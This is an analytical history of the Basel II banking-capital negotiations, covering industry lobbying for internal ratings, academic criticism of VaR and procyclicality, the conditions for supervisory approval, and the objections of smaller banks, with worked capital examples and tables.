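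The industry's proposals involved two levels of reliance on banks, internal ratings and portfolio models, and regulators could allow the first without the second. An internal rating is a bank's grade for an individual borrower, which the bank can link to a probability of default. A portfolio model calculates capital for all the loans together by combining these probabilities with estimates of potential losses and of how likely borrowers are to default together.

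Lall dates the IIF's campaign from November 1997. The IIF argued that banks' own systems were already in use and were more sensitive to risk than Basel I's weights. Lall says in a footnote, citing a newspaper report from that month, that the Committee first expressed interest in revising Basel I in response to a report by international bankers. ISDA's own proposals, published in 1998 in *Credit Risk and Regulatory Capital*, also favoured a gradual move towards models.

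Officials were sceptical at first. In September 1998, at the conference where the Committee announced its plan to revise Basel I, Bank of England staff said there were "significant hurdles" to basing capital requirements on internal systems. That year, two Federal Reserve economists, William Treacy and Mark Carey, found that rating systems at large American banks were much less advanced than people had assumed. Lall cites both as evidence of resistance the IIF had to overcome.

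The Committee reached a similar conclusion about portfolio models in its April 1999 report on credit-risk models. It said the main obstacles to using them for capital requirements were a shortage of data and the difficulty of validating the models. The Committee never dropped those objections during the Basel II negotiations, but it treated internal ratings differently.

### From the first consultation paper to the second

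In June 1999 the Basel Committee published its first consultation paper on the new accord, *A new capital adequacy framework*, in which it proposed to keep a modified version of Basel I as the standardised approach. The Committee wrote in the executive summary that internal ratings could help make risk assessment more accurate at "some sophisticated banks", with portfolio models to follow "at a later stage". Lall notes that the paper devoted only a few paragraphs to internal ratings and focused on commercial agencies' ratings. The second consultation paper, published in January 2001, specified a complete internal ratings-based (IRB) approach in foundation and advanced versions.

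In June 1999 the IIF also set up a Steering Committee on Regulatory Capital to make recommendations on the accord. Lall calls it the Basel Committee's main contact with the industry throughout the negotiations. He also emphasises that William McDonough, who chaired the Basel Committee for most of its work on Basel II, had spent 22 years at the First National Bank of Chicago and was a close associate of Dallara.

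During 2000 the steering committee published a report urging the Basel Committee to base capital requirements on internal ratings. John Bond, then the IIF's chairman, said this would bring individual banks' requirements closer to their actual risks. By the middle of the year, according to Lall, every member of the Basel Committee appeared to support the idea, and its working group on credit risk had begun working informally with the IIF. His source is an interview with a former member. Two IIF working groups helped many of the Basel Committee's subcommittees draft parts of the accord.

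After the second consultation paper appeared, the IIF listed seven areas, including internal ratings, in which the Committee had adopted its recommendations. The list shows a close match between what the IIF asked for and what it got, but a lobby group has reason to claim credit with its members. By the time smaller banks commented on the paper in 2001, the internal-ratings method was already well developed.

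Lall describes the internal ratings approach as "almost an afterthought" in the first paper and attributes its growth to the IIF's lobbying. However, the difference in length between the 1999 and 2001 papers exaggerates the change. The OCC, one of the American regulators on the Committee, told banks in its summary of the June 1999 paper that the Committee would develop the approach further, in consultation with the industry, and present it in a later document. The full specification in 2001 was therefore part of the plan. GlobalCapital's *Further Consultation on Regulatory Capital* reports that the Committee also prepared for it by surveying how banks used internal ratings.

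The idea had powerful supporters outside the IIF too. GlobalCapital's *The EU on Capital Adequacy* says the European Commission backed internal ratings and wanted to make them available to a wider range of institutions, since most already had some system for grading loans. Blom summarises a history of the negotiations by Daniel Tarullo, who later joined the Federal Reserve's board. In Tarullo's account, the Federal Reserve and the private sector together drove the process, and the Committee's members were drawn into designing a theoretically ideal system and neglected other options. Blom's own explanation is that participants heard a "skewed argument pool", in which market-based solutions dominated and few people wanted to express doubts.

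The case for the IIF's influence is therefore strongest for the details of the method, which its working groups helped to draft. Its role in the original decision is less clear. If the IIF changed the Committee's mind, it must have done much of the persuading between November 1997 and June 1999, and there is less evidence of its contacts with the Committee in those months than in 2000.

### What the Committee refused

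The Committee did not let banks use full portfolio models, and it kept control of the IRB formula and the correlations in it.

A bank that could choose its own correlations could have almost halved the capital required for some loans without changing its view of the borrowers. For the 100 million loan with a PD of 1% in the earlier example, the formula's correlation of about 0.19 led to a requirement of 7.4 million. With a correlation of 0.10, the default rate that the formula assumes for a very bad year would fall from 14% to 8%, and the requirement would fall to 3.8 million. A supervisor would also have struggled to prove the bank wrong, because estimating how defaults cluster requires data from several recessions.

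Banks also failed to prevent a new charge for operational risk. Blom says that the private sector fiercely opposed the charge and that its inclusion reflected what public officials wanted. These mixed results fit Young's (2010) finding in *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* that lobbying on Basel II sometimes succeeded, but that its success depended heavily on circumstances, including whether businesses disagreed with one another.

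### The "w factor" and the trading book

Credit derivatives gave banks another way to reduce their capital requirements. A bank can buy a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. It then depends on the seller instead of the borrower, so regulators may let it hold less capital against the loan. But the contract might not pay out as expected, for example because the parties disagree about whether a default has occurred. The Committee proposed a charge, known as the "w factor", so that banks would still hold some capital against the remaining risks.

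ISDA campaigned against the charge. According to Lall, it argued that losses on credit derivatives and repos, a form of secured short-term lending, had been minimal and that the contracts were enforceable. The Committee dropped the charge in September 2001. But the market was young and many contracts had never been through a severe downturn, so minimal past losses were weak evidence that the remaining risk was small.

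The Committee also accepted an industry argument about the trading book, the assets that a bank holds for trading. ISDA said that capital rules designed for loans might not suit these assets, because banks usually held them for short periods, could sell them more easily and valued them at market prices. A former Committee member told Lall that regulators had cut capital requirements for the trading book too far because the industry had convinced them, and that in good times "it's hard to go against the banks."

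This account is better evidence of influence than a match between what banks asked for and what they got, because a participant explains why the regulators agreed. But the participant gave it after the financial crisis, when officials had reason to regret the decision.

### Lower weights for rated securitisations

In a securitisation, investors buy slices, called tranches, of a pool of loans. Senior tranches take losses only after the junior ones are exhausted. In June 1999 the Committee proposed to link each tranche's risk weight to its credit rating, with the same weights for every bank.

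The European SecuritisationForum, a trade group, argued in 2001 that a securitisation tranche should never have a higher risk weight than a corporate loan with the same rating, and the IIF supported it. Lall says that the Committee then almost halved the weights for rated tranches under the IRB and reduced them again over the next two years to take account of features such as the number of separate loans in the pool. The final weights for the senior tranches of well-diversified pools were far below the original ones.

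| Rating | Proposed weight for all banks, 1999 | Final weight for IRB banks, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 20% | 7% |
| AA | 20% | 8% |
| A+ | 50% | 10% |
| A | 50% | 12% |
| BBB+ | 100% | 35% |

Basel II's table gives BBB tranches a weight of 60% and BB tranches 425%, up from the 150% proposed for BB in 1999. Lall lists 60% as the final weight for BB tranches, which would be another large reduction. The Committee therefore reduced the weights for highly rated tranches and raised them for risky ones. The reductions mattered more for most securitisations, since highly rated tranches usually made up most of the pool.

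The forum's argument depended on a rating meaning the same thing for a tranche as for a company. A tranche and a company can have the same probability of default but default in different conditions. A company may fail because of its own mistakes, while a senior tranche usually suffers losses only when a large share of the underlying borrowers default together. The tranche's losses are therefore more likely to occur when the bank is also losing money elsewhere.

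Banks also gained more room to use their own judgement. The 2001 paper let IRB banks estimate the probability of default for unrated securitisation exposures. In January 2004, again at the industry's request, the Committee allowed them to use internal ratings for the credit lines that supported securitisations, which banks had exploited under Basel I.

The standardised weights for tranches rated from AAA to BBB stayed at the levels proposed in 1999. A bank on the standardised approach therefore needed 1.6 million of capital for a 100 million senior AAA tranche, while an IRB bank needed about 0.6 million.

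## 2001: the academic warnings and the regulators' response

On 31 May 2001, seven researchers, five of them at the London School of Economics, responded to the Basel Committee's request for comments on its January paper. In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), they warned that the new accord could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. They worried most that banks would use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

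### Endogenous risk and the fall of the dollar

Daníelsson and colleagues objected that VaR models estimate risk from past prices and ignore how banks will react, as if risk were like the weather, which does not change when people prepare for it. But traders who expect a market to become riskier may sell, and their sales move prices. Risk that depends in this way on what people in the market do is called endogenous. Ignoring it does little harm in calm markets, where some traders buy while others sell, but in a crisis many of them want to sell the same thing at once.

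Their example was the dollar's fall against the yen in 1998. Banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen at low Japanese interest rates and bought dollar assets that paid more. They also profited as the dollar rose, and that summer most people expected it to reach 150 yen or even 200. Russia's default in August weakened the dollar instead. Some investors had placed automatic orders to sell if their losses reached a set level, and others had to sell because their lenders demanded more collateral. These sales pushed the dollar lower and forced more sales, and in October it fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. An investor who had borrowed 131 million yen to hold 1 million dollars could now repay only 112 million yen.

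Past prices gave little warning of this, because the danger came from the number of investors who held the same position. However, the example doesn't show that capital rules made the fall worse. The evidence for that claim comes from simulations of a market where some firms take more risk than others. In the simulations, when prices fall, cautious firms sell and bolder ones would normally buy. A VaR limit stops the bolder firms from buying, so prices fall further, and in some cases the market breaks down altogether.

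This result was theoretical. A year earlier, in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2000) had acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether regulation had this effect in practice. He thought regulators should have to show that it did not.

### What VaR leaves out

VaR does not show how large a loss could be on the 1% of days when losses exceed it. Daníelsson and colleagues gave the example of an asset with a VaR of 1 million, whose maximum loss could be 1.1 million or 100 million without changing the VaR. If the VaR is a one-day figure, the 1996 rules would require about 9.5 million of capital in either case, which is far more than the first loss and less than a tenth of the second.

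A bank could exploit this. Suppose a contract earns 10,000 on most days but loses 50 million on one day in 200. Taken alone, it has a 99% VaR of zero, because the loss occurs on only 0.5% of days. Daníelsson's 2000 paper describes how a bank could use options to lower its reported VaR while increasing its largest possible losses. He also discussed an alternative measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR. This measure would distinguish between the two assets in the example.

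Both papers questioned the 99% threshold. A bank should expect its losses to exceed its VaR two or three times a year, whereas capital rules exist to prevent crises that may occur only once in decades. The Committee set its multiplier of 3 partly to address this problem, but the multiplier raised every bank's requirement in the same proportion, however large its losses beyond the threshold might be.

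Daníelsson also tested how accurate VaR forecasts were. He applied four standard methods to market prices from the 1990s, making about 2,500 daily forecasts for each asset. Two of the methods are GARCH models, which follow recent volatility, and one of these allows for more frequent extreme movements than a normal distribution does. The other two are historical simulation and extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest past movements. He divided the number of days on which the loss exceeded the VaR by the number expected, so an accurate method scores about 1 and a method that underestimates risk scores above 1. The table gives the scores for forecasts that used 1,000 days of past prices.

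| Asset | GARCH, normal distribution | GARCH, more extreme movements | Historical simulation | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares (S&P 500) | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| US government bonds | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Oil | 1.67 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hong Kong shares (Hang Seng) | 1.90 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Microsoft shares | 1.98 | 1.60 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Pound against the dollar | 1.85 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

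Daníelsson considered a score between 0.8 and 1.2 acceptable. Only 18 of the 72 scores were in that range, including those for forecasts that used 300 and 2,000 days of prices. Even a perfect method would miss the range about a quarter of the time with 2,500 forecasts, so chance explains some of the failures, but these methods missed it three-quarters of the time. Daníelsson accepted that a skilled modeller could do better on a specific problem, though he thought this would be harder for a bank's whole portfolio.

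Another of his criticisms applied to the concession on correlations that banks had won in 1996. He cited research in which the correlation between the American and German markets was 0.09 when both were rising and 0.52 when both were falling. Diversification may therefore protect a bank less when markets are falling, which is when it most needs protection.

### How far the warnings applied to loans

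The academics' warning about booms and busts applied to the IRB approach. Suppose a bank estimates a company's PD at 0.5% in a boom and 1% in a recession. With the other inputs as in the earlier example, the capital required for a loan of 100 million rises from 5.6 million to 7.4 million. Basel I required 8 million in both periods. In the recession, the bank is also losing capital as borrowers default, and investors may be unwilling to provide more, so it may have to cut its lending, which deepens the recession. In the boom, the lower requirement lets the bank lend more on the same capital.

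Rules that amplify the economic cycle in this way are called procyclical. Daníelsson and colleagues thought banks' internal ratings might be more procyclical than commercial agencies' ratings, because banks typically did not assess a borrower over the whole cycle. The final IRB formula softens the effect slightly, because its correlation falls as the PD rises. If the correlation had stayed at its value for a PD of 0.5%, the requirement in the example would have risen to 8.2 million.

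The criticism that VaR ignores the largest losses applied only partly to the IRB. Like VaR, the IRB formula ignores losses beyond a threshold, in this case the worst year in a thousand. For a PD of 1%, it gives a default rate of 14% in such a year and 22% in the worst year in ten thousand. But regulators had fixed the formula, so a bank could not use options to change its shape, as it could with VaR, and could change only the inputs. The technical objections to short price histories and ten-day forecasts applied only to market risk.

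Daníelsson argued in 2000 that the case for using models in regulation was even weaker for credit risk, where reliable data were scarce. This was a strong argument against letting banks use complete portfolio models, which the Committee also refused to allow. It was a weaker argument against the IRB, though scarce data still made it hard to check a bank's estimates of PD and loss given default. The academics also warned that banks employed large teams of specialists to build these systems, and that regulators, especially in poorer countries, could not match that expertise.

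The argument about endogenous risk applies less directly to loans, which banks cannot usually sell as quickly as currencies or shares. But banks can still all reduce their lending at once, and a common formula may make this more likely. The Committee faced a trade-off because a fixed formula is harder for an individual bank to manipulate but makes banks' reactions more alike.

### What the critics accepted and proposed

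Daníelsson and colleagues approved of parts of the accord. They welcomed capital requirements that depended more closely on risk, and wrote that leaving risk assessment to banks was "in principle, beneficial". They also supported the supervisory review in Pillar 2, although they worried that some countries would use its flexibility to favour their own banks.

The academics wanted less regulation of operational risk than the Basel Committee did. They argued that these losses usually affect one bank and do not spread, and that the data were too poor for reliable models. A bank running an almost riskless share-index fund would need capital for it, while competitors outside banking would not. They suspected that the operational-risk charge was meant to replace capital that the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach would remove. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Committee was setting the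 charge to keep total capital unchanged on average. Dropping it without a replacement would have lowered banks' capital requirements.

The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, an independent group made up mainly of American academics, had objected in February in *The Basel Committee's Revised Capital Accord Proposal* (2001). It criticised the draft, which ran to well over 400 pages, for being precise without being accurate. The group argued that the draft would give banks more discretion over how to measure their risks and national regulators more discretion over which models to accept, and that complex rules would then make it difficult to hold a regulator to account for being too lenient. It also called some of the numbers arbitrary, including the 20% of minimum capital planned for operational risk.

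The Shadow Committee proposed requiring large banks to fund part of their assets with long-term subordinated debt, alongside simple rules such as a leverage ratio. If a bank fails, holders of this debt are repaid only after depositors and other lenders, and they don't share in its profits if its risks pay off. They would therefore demand a higher interest rate from a riskier bank, and regulators could use a rising rate as a signal to intervene. The plan would work less well if investors expected the government to rescue them, because they would have less reason to charge more for risk.

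### What regulators answered and changed

The Basel Committee's *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord*, published on 25 June 2001, reported more than 250 comments. The Committee wrote that it remained "strongly committed" to the three pillars and to greater risk sensitivity, and that the comments had supported both. It also postponed the accord until 2005. According to Investment Executive's *Basel committee delaying implementation of accord*, the Committee cited the quality of the comments and its wish to continue "working cooperatively with the industry".

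The most detailed public reply came from Roger Ferguson, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve's board. Ferguson (2001), in *Credit Risk Management*, argued that critics should compare markets that use formal models with markets that do not. Without models, he said, firms would know in a crisis that their risk had risen but not by how much, and trading would be more likely to stop. Ferguson (2002), in *Financial Engineering and Financial Stability*, gave three reasons why fears of herding might be exaggerated:

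- Federal Reserve examiners had found that banks built their VaR models in very different ways.
- Firms had different customers, products and appetites for risk.
- Managers also relied on judgement and on limits that did not come from the models.

He accepted part of the criticism. In 2001 he acknowledged that models could underestimate risk when many firms unknowingly held the same position, as in 1998, and that there was no easy way to correct for this. A year later he warned that rigid requirements for risk models would make herding more likely.

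Ferguson's comparison did not fully answer the academics, because they objected to basing capital requirements on the models, and banks could use models for their own decisions without such a rule. The variety that examiners saw was evidence, but it did not show that banks would behave differently from one another in a crisis. Daníelsson (2003), in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, made the same objection to a study of six American banks, whose daily trading revenues had an average correlation of only 12%. He pointed out that an average is weak evidence about extreme conditions.

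Andrew Crockett, general manager of the BIS, addressed procyclicality in remarks that Daníelsson quotes. He said that financial systems are procyclical even without regulation, that the requirements were only minimums, and that supervisors should not apply them mechanically. He also recommended measures of credit risk that did not change too much in the short term. This would help, but such measures are also slower to respond when a borrower becomes riskier.

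The Basel Committee did make one change aimed at this problem. In July 2002, it agreed that IRB banks must run conservative stress tests of their credit risk to ensure that they held enough capital above the minimum. A bank with a buffer has less need to cut lending when its requirement rises. The Committee also agreed on an overall capital floor for the first two years. Daníelsson objected that because each bank would run its own stress test, the tests ignored how banks affect one another. He wanted supervisors to test the whole system. A committee of central banks had considered system-wide tests in 2000 and doubted that the conditions for useful results existed.

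The charge for operational risk changed more visibly. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Basel Committee Backs Off Capital Standard Proposal* (2001), the Committee cut its target from 20% of minimum capital to 12% after banks protested. The Committee noted that banks also used insurance against these losses.

By 2003, regulators and critics described the revisions very differently. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Banking Agencies Announce Publication of Basel Accord Consultative Paper* (2003) called the proposals "substantially revised" in response to comments. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *The Latest Revisions to Basel II and Implementation Plans* (2003) dismissed the latest changes as "minor tinkering with the risk weights". The Basel Committee had changed many details but kept the structure that the critics opposed.

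### Why the main criticisms had little effect

The best-documented explanation is that senior officials thought the critics were wrong or had exaggerated the danger. Ferguson and Crockett both gave their reasons in public. But officials were not unanimous. John Hawke, who headed the OCC, said in 2003 that Basel II was far more complex than it needed to be. Borio, at the BIS, argued in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003) that regulation should pay more attention to the stability of the financial system as a whole.

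Banks were also already exploiting Basel I, as is well documented. Crockett (2003), in *Central banking, financial stability and Basel II*, said the old rules were outdated and that banks had learned to "game" them. This explains why regulators wanted to replace Basel I, but not why they preferred the IRB approach to a simpler rule.

Timing is a weak explanation, and only an inferred one. The academics wrote after the Committee had published a full IRB method, but other critics had objected much earlier. *Improving the Basle Committee's New Capital Adequacy Framework*, by the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committees of Europe, Japan, and the U.S., appeared on 14 June 1999, the same month as the first consultation paper, and recommended subordinated debt. The Committee also had three years after the academics' response to change its plans.

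There is some evidence that the lack of a ready alternative mattered. Daníelsson reported in 2003 that defenders of Basel II commonly called it the best system on offer, and he quoted Philippe Jorion, another academic, who complained that the critics "fail to offer plausible alternatives". The 2001 response had deliberately not addressed what kind of regulation would be best. But Daníelsson had suggested simple capital ratios that banks could fall below in a crisis, or a system in which banks insured one another, and the Shadow Committee had a detailed proposal. Crockett later supported compulsory subordinated debt for large institutions, after moving to JP Morgan, according to GlobalCapital's *JP Morgan President Looks To Basel III*. The critics still lacked a way to turn endogenous risk into a capital requirement for an individual bank.

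The remaining explanation is that no organised interest group pressed the academics' main points. The Basel Committee had made consultation with the industry "a priority" since January 2001, according to one of its activity reports. The charge for operational risk, where the academics and much of the industry agreed, fell by two-fifths. Some American banks had their own lobby on this issue, the Financial Guardian Group, according to testimony by Federal Financial Analytics. The people who would bear the cost of a future banking crisis had no comparable group.

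The industry did not always support models, though. In a letter dated 31 May 2001, the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade group, called banks' credit-risk models "simply not ready for use as a regulatory capital standard", according to GlobalCapital's *Banks May Flee Capital Rule By Moving Activities Outside*. Banks also opposed the operational risk charge but did not get it removed altogether. It is plausible that the academics failed because they lacked organised support, but this is an inference from who objected and what changed, and no regulator's own account supports it.

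## 2001 to 2007: the conditions for approval and the objections of smaller banks

Smaller banks, unlike the academic critics, had trade associations to press their case. They complained that Basel II would let their largest competitors hold less capital by using the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which few small banks could afford. The strength of that complaint depended on what supervisors required of a bank before letting it use the approach.

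### What a bank had to show its supervisor

Supervisory pre-approval means that a firm may rely on its own risk assessment only after its regulator has conducted an examination and given permission. Under the 2004 Basel II text published by the BIS, a bank had to satisfy its supervisor that it met the conditions for the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, both when it applied and for as long as it used the approach.

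| Condition | What the bank needed |
|---|---|
| Data | At least five years of records to estimate the probability of default (PD). Banks that estimated their own loss given default (LGD) needed at least seven, and ideally a whole economic cycle |
| Independent control | A unit separate from the staff who made the loans, to run and test the rating system, and a yearly review by internal auditors |
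| Use in its own business | Ratings that played an essential part in approving loans, managing risk and allocating capital |
| Track record | Three years' use of a rating system that broadly met the standards |
| Trial period | At least a year of calculating its requirement under both Basel I and the new method |

The bank also needed at least seven grades for borrowers that had not defaulted. Its board, or a board committee, had to approve the system's main features.

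The third condition, known as the use test, gave banks a reason to estimate risk honestly. A bank that set a borrower's PD too low would need less capital, but it might also charge that borrower too little interest. However, the Committee let banks use different estimates for pricing and for capital if they documented the differences and showed that they were reasonable. This made sense because a loan's price should reflect the risk over its whole life, while the IRB's PD covers one year. But it also meant that a bank could use a low estimate for capital without charging the borrower a low interest rate.

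The control unit's independence was also limited. Its staff helped choose and validate the models, and they worked for the bank whose capital requirement depended on the results. National supervisors could demand an external audit, but the accord did not oblige them to. Each supervisor had to devise its own procedures for judging whether estimates were "reasonably accurate", so two countries could apply the same condition differently.

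A bank could lose its permission to use the IRB, but not automatically. If it stopped meeting a condition, it had to agree a plan with its supervisor to fix this, or show that the failing had no material effect on its risk. If it did neither, the supervisor would reconsider the permission and, in the meantime, consider asking for extra capital. Under the 1996 rules for market risk, by contrast, ten exceptions in a year normally raised a bank's multiplier automatically. A supervisor might also hesitate to withdraw permission from a bank in difficulty, because the bank's capital requirement could jump when investors were least willing to provide capital.

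For the first three years, national supervisors could relax some of these conditions, including the three-year track record. They could also accept two years of data instead of five for retail loans and for corporate PDs under the foundation version, with the minimum rising by one year annually. A bank without longer records could therefore start in 2007 with estimates based only on 2005 and 2006, before the financial crisis. The Committee did not relax the seven-year minimum for corporate LGDs. It also set a temporary minimum LGD of 10% for mortgages, because house-price cycles can be too long for short records to capture.

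### The transitional floors

The Committee limited how quickly a bank's capital requirement could fall. During the first years of Basel II, an IRB bank also had to calculate its requirement under Basel I, and its Basel II requirement could not fall below a set percentage of that figure.

| Year beginning at the end of | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 95% | Trial period only |
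| 2007 | 90% | 90% |
| 2008 | 80% | 80% |

Suppose a bank on the foundation approach needed 8 billion of capital under Basel I, and its new calculation gave 6 billion. The floor would raise its requirement to 7.6 billion in 2007, 7.2 billion in 2008 and 6.4 billion in 2009. It would get the full reduction only when the floor ended.

The floors mattered more for some banks than for others. In the fifth impact study, the average large bank using the advanced approach expected its capital requirement to fall by about 7%, which even the 90% floor would have allowed. In the fourth study (QIS-4), the median American institution expected a fall of 26%, which both floors would have limited.

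The Committee said it was prepared to keep the floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged, and that supervisors should apply similar floors to banks that adopted the IRB later. But it expected floors based on Basel I to become increasingly impractical, and it wanted supervisors to be free to design a different floor for each bank. The floors thus protected against a sudden fall in capital or an early failure of the models, but not against estimates that became too low after several years. Much later, the Committee agreed a permanent output floor of 72.5% of the standardised figure.

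### Why large banks had the advantage

A bank of any size needs databases, specialists and auditors to use the IRB approach. The cost of these rises with the bank's size, but much more slowly than the amount of capital the bank can save.

The results of the fifth impact study imply that 100 million of mortgages would need roughly 2.9 million of capital under the standardised approach and 1.4 million under the IRB. If a bank's shareholders expect a return of 15% and it can borrow at 5%, replacing the difference with debt saves it about 0.14 million a year.

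*An Update of the New Basel Capital Accord* (Marinangel, 2006) is testimony to the US Senate on behalf of America's Community Bankers (ACB), a trade association of small banks. Marinangel ran McHenry Savings Bank in Illinois, which had $275 million of assets. If all its assets had been mortgages, the IRB would have saved the bank about $400,000 a year. A bank a thousand times larger would have saved about $400 million. If the necessary data and staff cost $2 million a year, the IRB would pay for itself only at a bank with more than about $1.4 billion of mortgages.

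Small banks also had a statistical disadvantage. Basel II required every bank to add a margin for error to its estimates, and the margin had to be larger where the data were weaker. For example, two banks might both have seen their corporate borrowers default at a rate of 1% a year for five years, one with 200 loans and the other with 20,000. If defaults are independent, the standard error of the estimated probability of default is about 0.3 percentage points at the small bank and 0.03 at the large one.

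The accord did not prescribe a formula for the margin. If the supervisor wanted two standard errors, the small bank would have to use a PD of 1.63% and the large one 1.06%. With the other inputs as in the earlier examples, 100 million of loans would require 8.7 million of capital at the small bank and 7.5 million at the large one. The small bank would need more than the 8 million that Basel I required, even though its borrowers were no riskier than the large bank's.

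The rules let smaller banks pool their default records with other banks, or match their own grades to a rating agency's and use the agency's default rates. In either case, they had to show that the borrowers and rating criteria were comparable to their own. They could also buy a model, but they still had to document how it worked, even if the seller regarded that as a trade secret.

Some smaller banks did expect to qualify. In the fifth impact study, 108 of the smaller G10 banks supplied figures for the foundation approach, but only 12 for the advanced approach, which needed more data. Many of these banks would still have been far larger than McHenry, so the study does not show that the IRB was practical for a community bank.

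### The objections from smaller banks and emerging markets

According to Lall, ACB told the Basel Committee that the accord would benefit only the most complex international banks and leave most American institutions with an expensive set of rules. It argued that small banks would be less competitive because they lacked the resources to develop an IRB system. Midwest Bank, a regional bank, complained that the few banks that qualified would need less capital than the other 99% for the same assets. A Japanese association of regional banks raised similar concerns.

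Small banks also worried that they would become subject to rules meant for international banks. Bank Director's *Bank Capital Standards Revisited* pointed out that regulators had soon applied the previous standards to all banks. If they did so again, community banks would have to pay for models too.

Emerging-market institutions made three related complaints, which Lall also reports:

- The Reserve Bank of India expected a "significant increase" in capital charges for emerging-market banks because they would not qualify for internal ratings.
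- The People's Bank of China said the proposals mainly met the needs of large, complex banks in the G10 countries.
- South Africa's Banking Council said that the Committee had promised competitive equality, but smaller banks might be unable to afford the investment that would give larger ones an advantage.

India's objection needs some qualification, because the final standardised approach kept the weight for companies without a credit rating at 100%, as under Basel I. Few companies in emerging markets had ratings, so the capital requirement for much of a bank's corporate lending would not have changed. Any increase would probably have come from the new charge for operational risk and the 150% weight for the lowest-rated borrowers. The argument about competition did not depend on an increase, because an Indian bank whose requirement stayed the same could still lose business to a foreign IRB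 bank whose requirement had fallen.

America's Community Bankers (ACB) did not oppose internal models in principle. After the January 2001 proposal, it wrote to American regulators that less complex institutions should be free to develop models suited to their circumstances. It also thought other parts of the accord, such as the recognition of ways to reduce credit risk, could help community banks. Global Custodian's *ACB: Basel II Study Raises Concerns About Competitive Impact On Community Banks* reports that ACB suggested a simplified form of risk modelling as one alternative.

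The small banks were therefore concerned mainly with fair competition rather than the safety of the system. Regulators could have satisfied ACB by raising requirements for large banks or by lowering them for small ones, but lowering them would have left the system with less capital. The academics who warned about booms and crashes could not count on community banks for support.

### Why the objections came too late

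The Basel Committee published its detailed IRB proposal on 16 January 2001 and asked for comments by 31 May. The FDIC told American banks in its *Summary of the Basel Committee's "The New Basel Capital Accord"* (2001) that the Committee meant to finish by the end of that year. A vice president of the Independent Community Bankers of America, another small-bank association, later told Lall that the association had become involved quite late, by which time large banks had convinced the Committee and modelling already seemed the way to go.

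Lall argues that this timing mattered more than money. He calculates that the five or so American banks with the most influence on the accord held only 36% of US deposits, so smaller banks together were not short of resources. Large banks learned of the Committee's plans earlier because their executives knew the regulators. Once the Committee had spent years on the IRB and faced criticism for delays, it had little interest in starting again.

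The Committee's treatment of emerging markets offers some support for this. They had no seats on it, although some took part in a liaison group. At a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, five large emerging markets protested about the effects on competition, and the Committee's chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". Lall's source was a former representative on the Committee. The remark suggests McDonough thought the main decision was no longer open, though one person's recollection several years later is limited evidence.

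Small banks were not completely shut out before 2001, since the June 1999 paper was public. But its few paragraphs on internal ratings gave no formula that a community bank could use to work out what its competitors would gain. Only a well-informed association would have seen the threat at that stage.

The 2001 paper did not settle every detail either. The BIS text lists several significant changes after April 2003 alone, including to the treatment of expected losses, collateral and guarantees, and some consumer credit. Lall therefore understates the revisions in saying that the Committee made only very minor changes to its methods for credit risk between 2001 and 2004. The Committee was still willing to revise the IRB but not to give it up, and a better-designed IRB was of little use to small banks that could not adopt it.

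### The dispute in the United States

The objectors had a second chance when each country put the accord into its own rules. The United States has many small banks, and they could appeal to Congress as well as to regulators. In August 2003 the American agencies proposed to apply Basel II to only some institutions. America's Community Bankers (2003) responded to the proposal, and the association later testified in both houses of Congress. In its House testimony, it called Basel II one of the most important regulatory initiatives for community banks and discussed the accord's likely effect on mergers.

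Some members of Congress sympathised with the smaller banks. According to Lall, the House Financial Services Committee criticised regulators in 2003 for putting American regional banks at a disadvantage. ACB supported a bill from Representatives Spencer Bachus, a Republican, and Carolyn Maloney, a Democrat, that would have required a unified American position on Basel II.

The regulators disagreed about how far to trust the new calculations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and so has to pay when a bank fails, defended the leverage ratio. Because this ratio ignores risk weights, a bank cannot improve it by lowering its estimates of PD or LGD. QIS-4 strengthened the FDIC's case by forecasting large falls in required capital and finding that banks gave different estimates for the same loans.

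The Basel Committee had left countries free to keep such a ratio. According to the BIS text, a country might do so because any measure of risk may be inaccurate, or because its regulator may want to limit how much of a bank's funding comes from debt. The text also says that the ratio may sometimes require more capital than the risk-based measure.

To count as "well capitalised" in the United States, a bank needed tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and, under the leverage ratio, 5% of its total assets. A bank with risk-weighted assets of $90 billion and total assets of $100 billion would need $5.4 billion to meet the first test and $5 billion to meet the second. If the advanced IRB cut the first figure by 31%, the median fall in QIS-4, it would drop to $3.7 billion. The bank would still need $5 billion to meet the leverage ratio, so it could use only $0.4 billion of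 the $1.7 billion reduction.

The leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company, so if it is a bank's tightest constraint, the bank has a reason to choose the riskier asset. The American version also left out most off-balance-sheet commitments. A risk-based requirement addresses both problems, and a leverage ratio limits the damage if the risk estimates are wrong, so there is a good case for using the two together.

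In October 2005, the agencies proposed Basel IA, a more detailed version of the existing rules, for banks outside Basel II. ACB supported the effort, but CU Times' *ACB Concerned with Basel IA Proposal, Supports Standardized Option for Large Banks* (2007) reports that the association thought the proposal failed to ensure fair competition. ACB called the advanced methods "too costly, burdensome and complex" and wanted every bank to have a choice, with small banks free to stay on Basel I and the largest banks free to use the standardised approach. Later in 2007, the agencies dropped Basel IA and chose to develop a standardised option for smaller banks instead.

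The agencies' final Basel II rule, published in December 2007, made the advanced IRB approach compulsory only for banks with at least $250 billion of total assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure. Other banks could apply to use it or remain on the existing rules. The agencies kept the leverage ratio and set stricter transitional floors than the Basel Committee had, at 95%, 90% and 85% of the Basel I requirement over three years. In the earlier example, where the Basel I requirement was 8 billion, the lowest American floor would be 6.8 billion, compared with 6.4 billion under the Committee's timetable.

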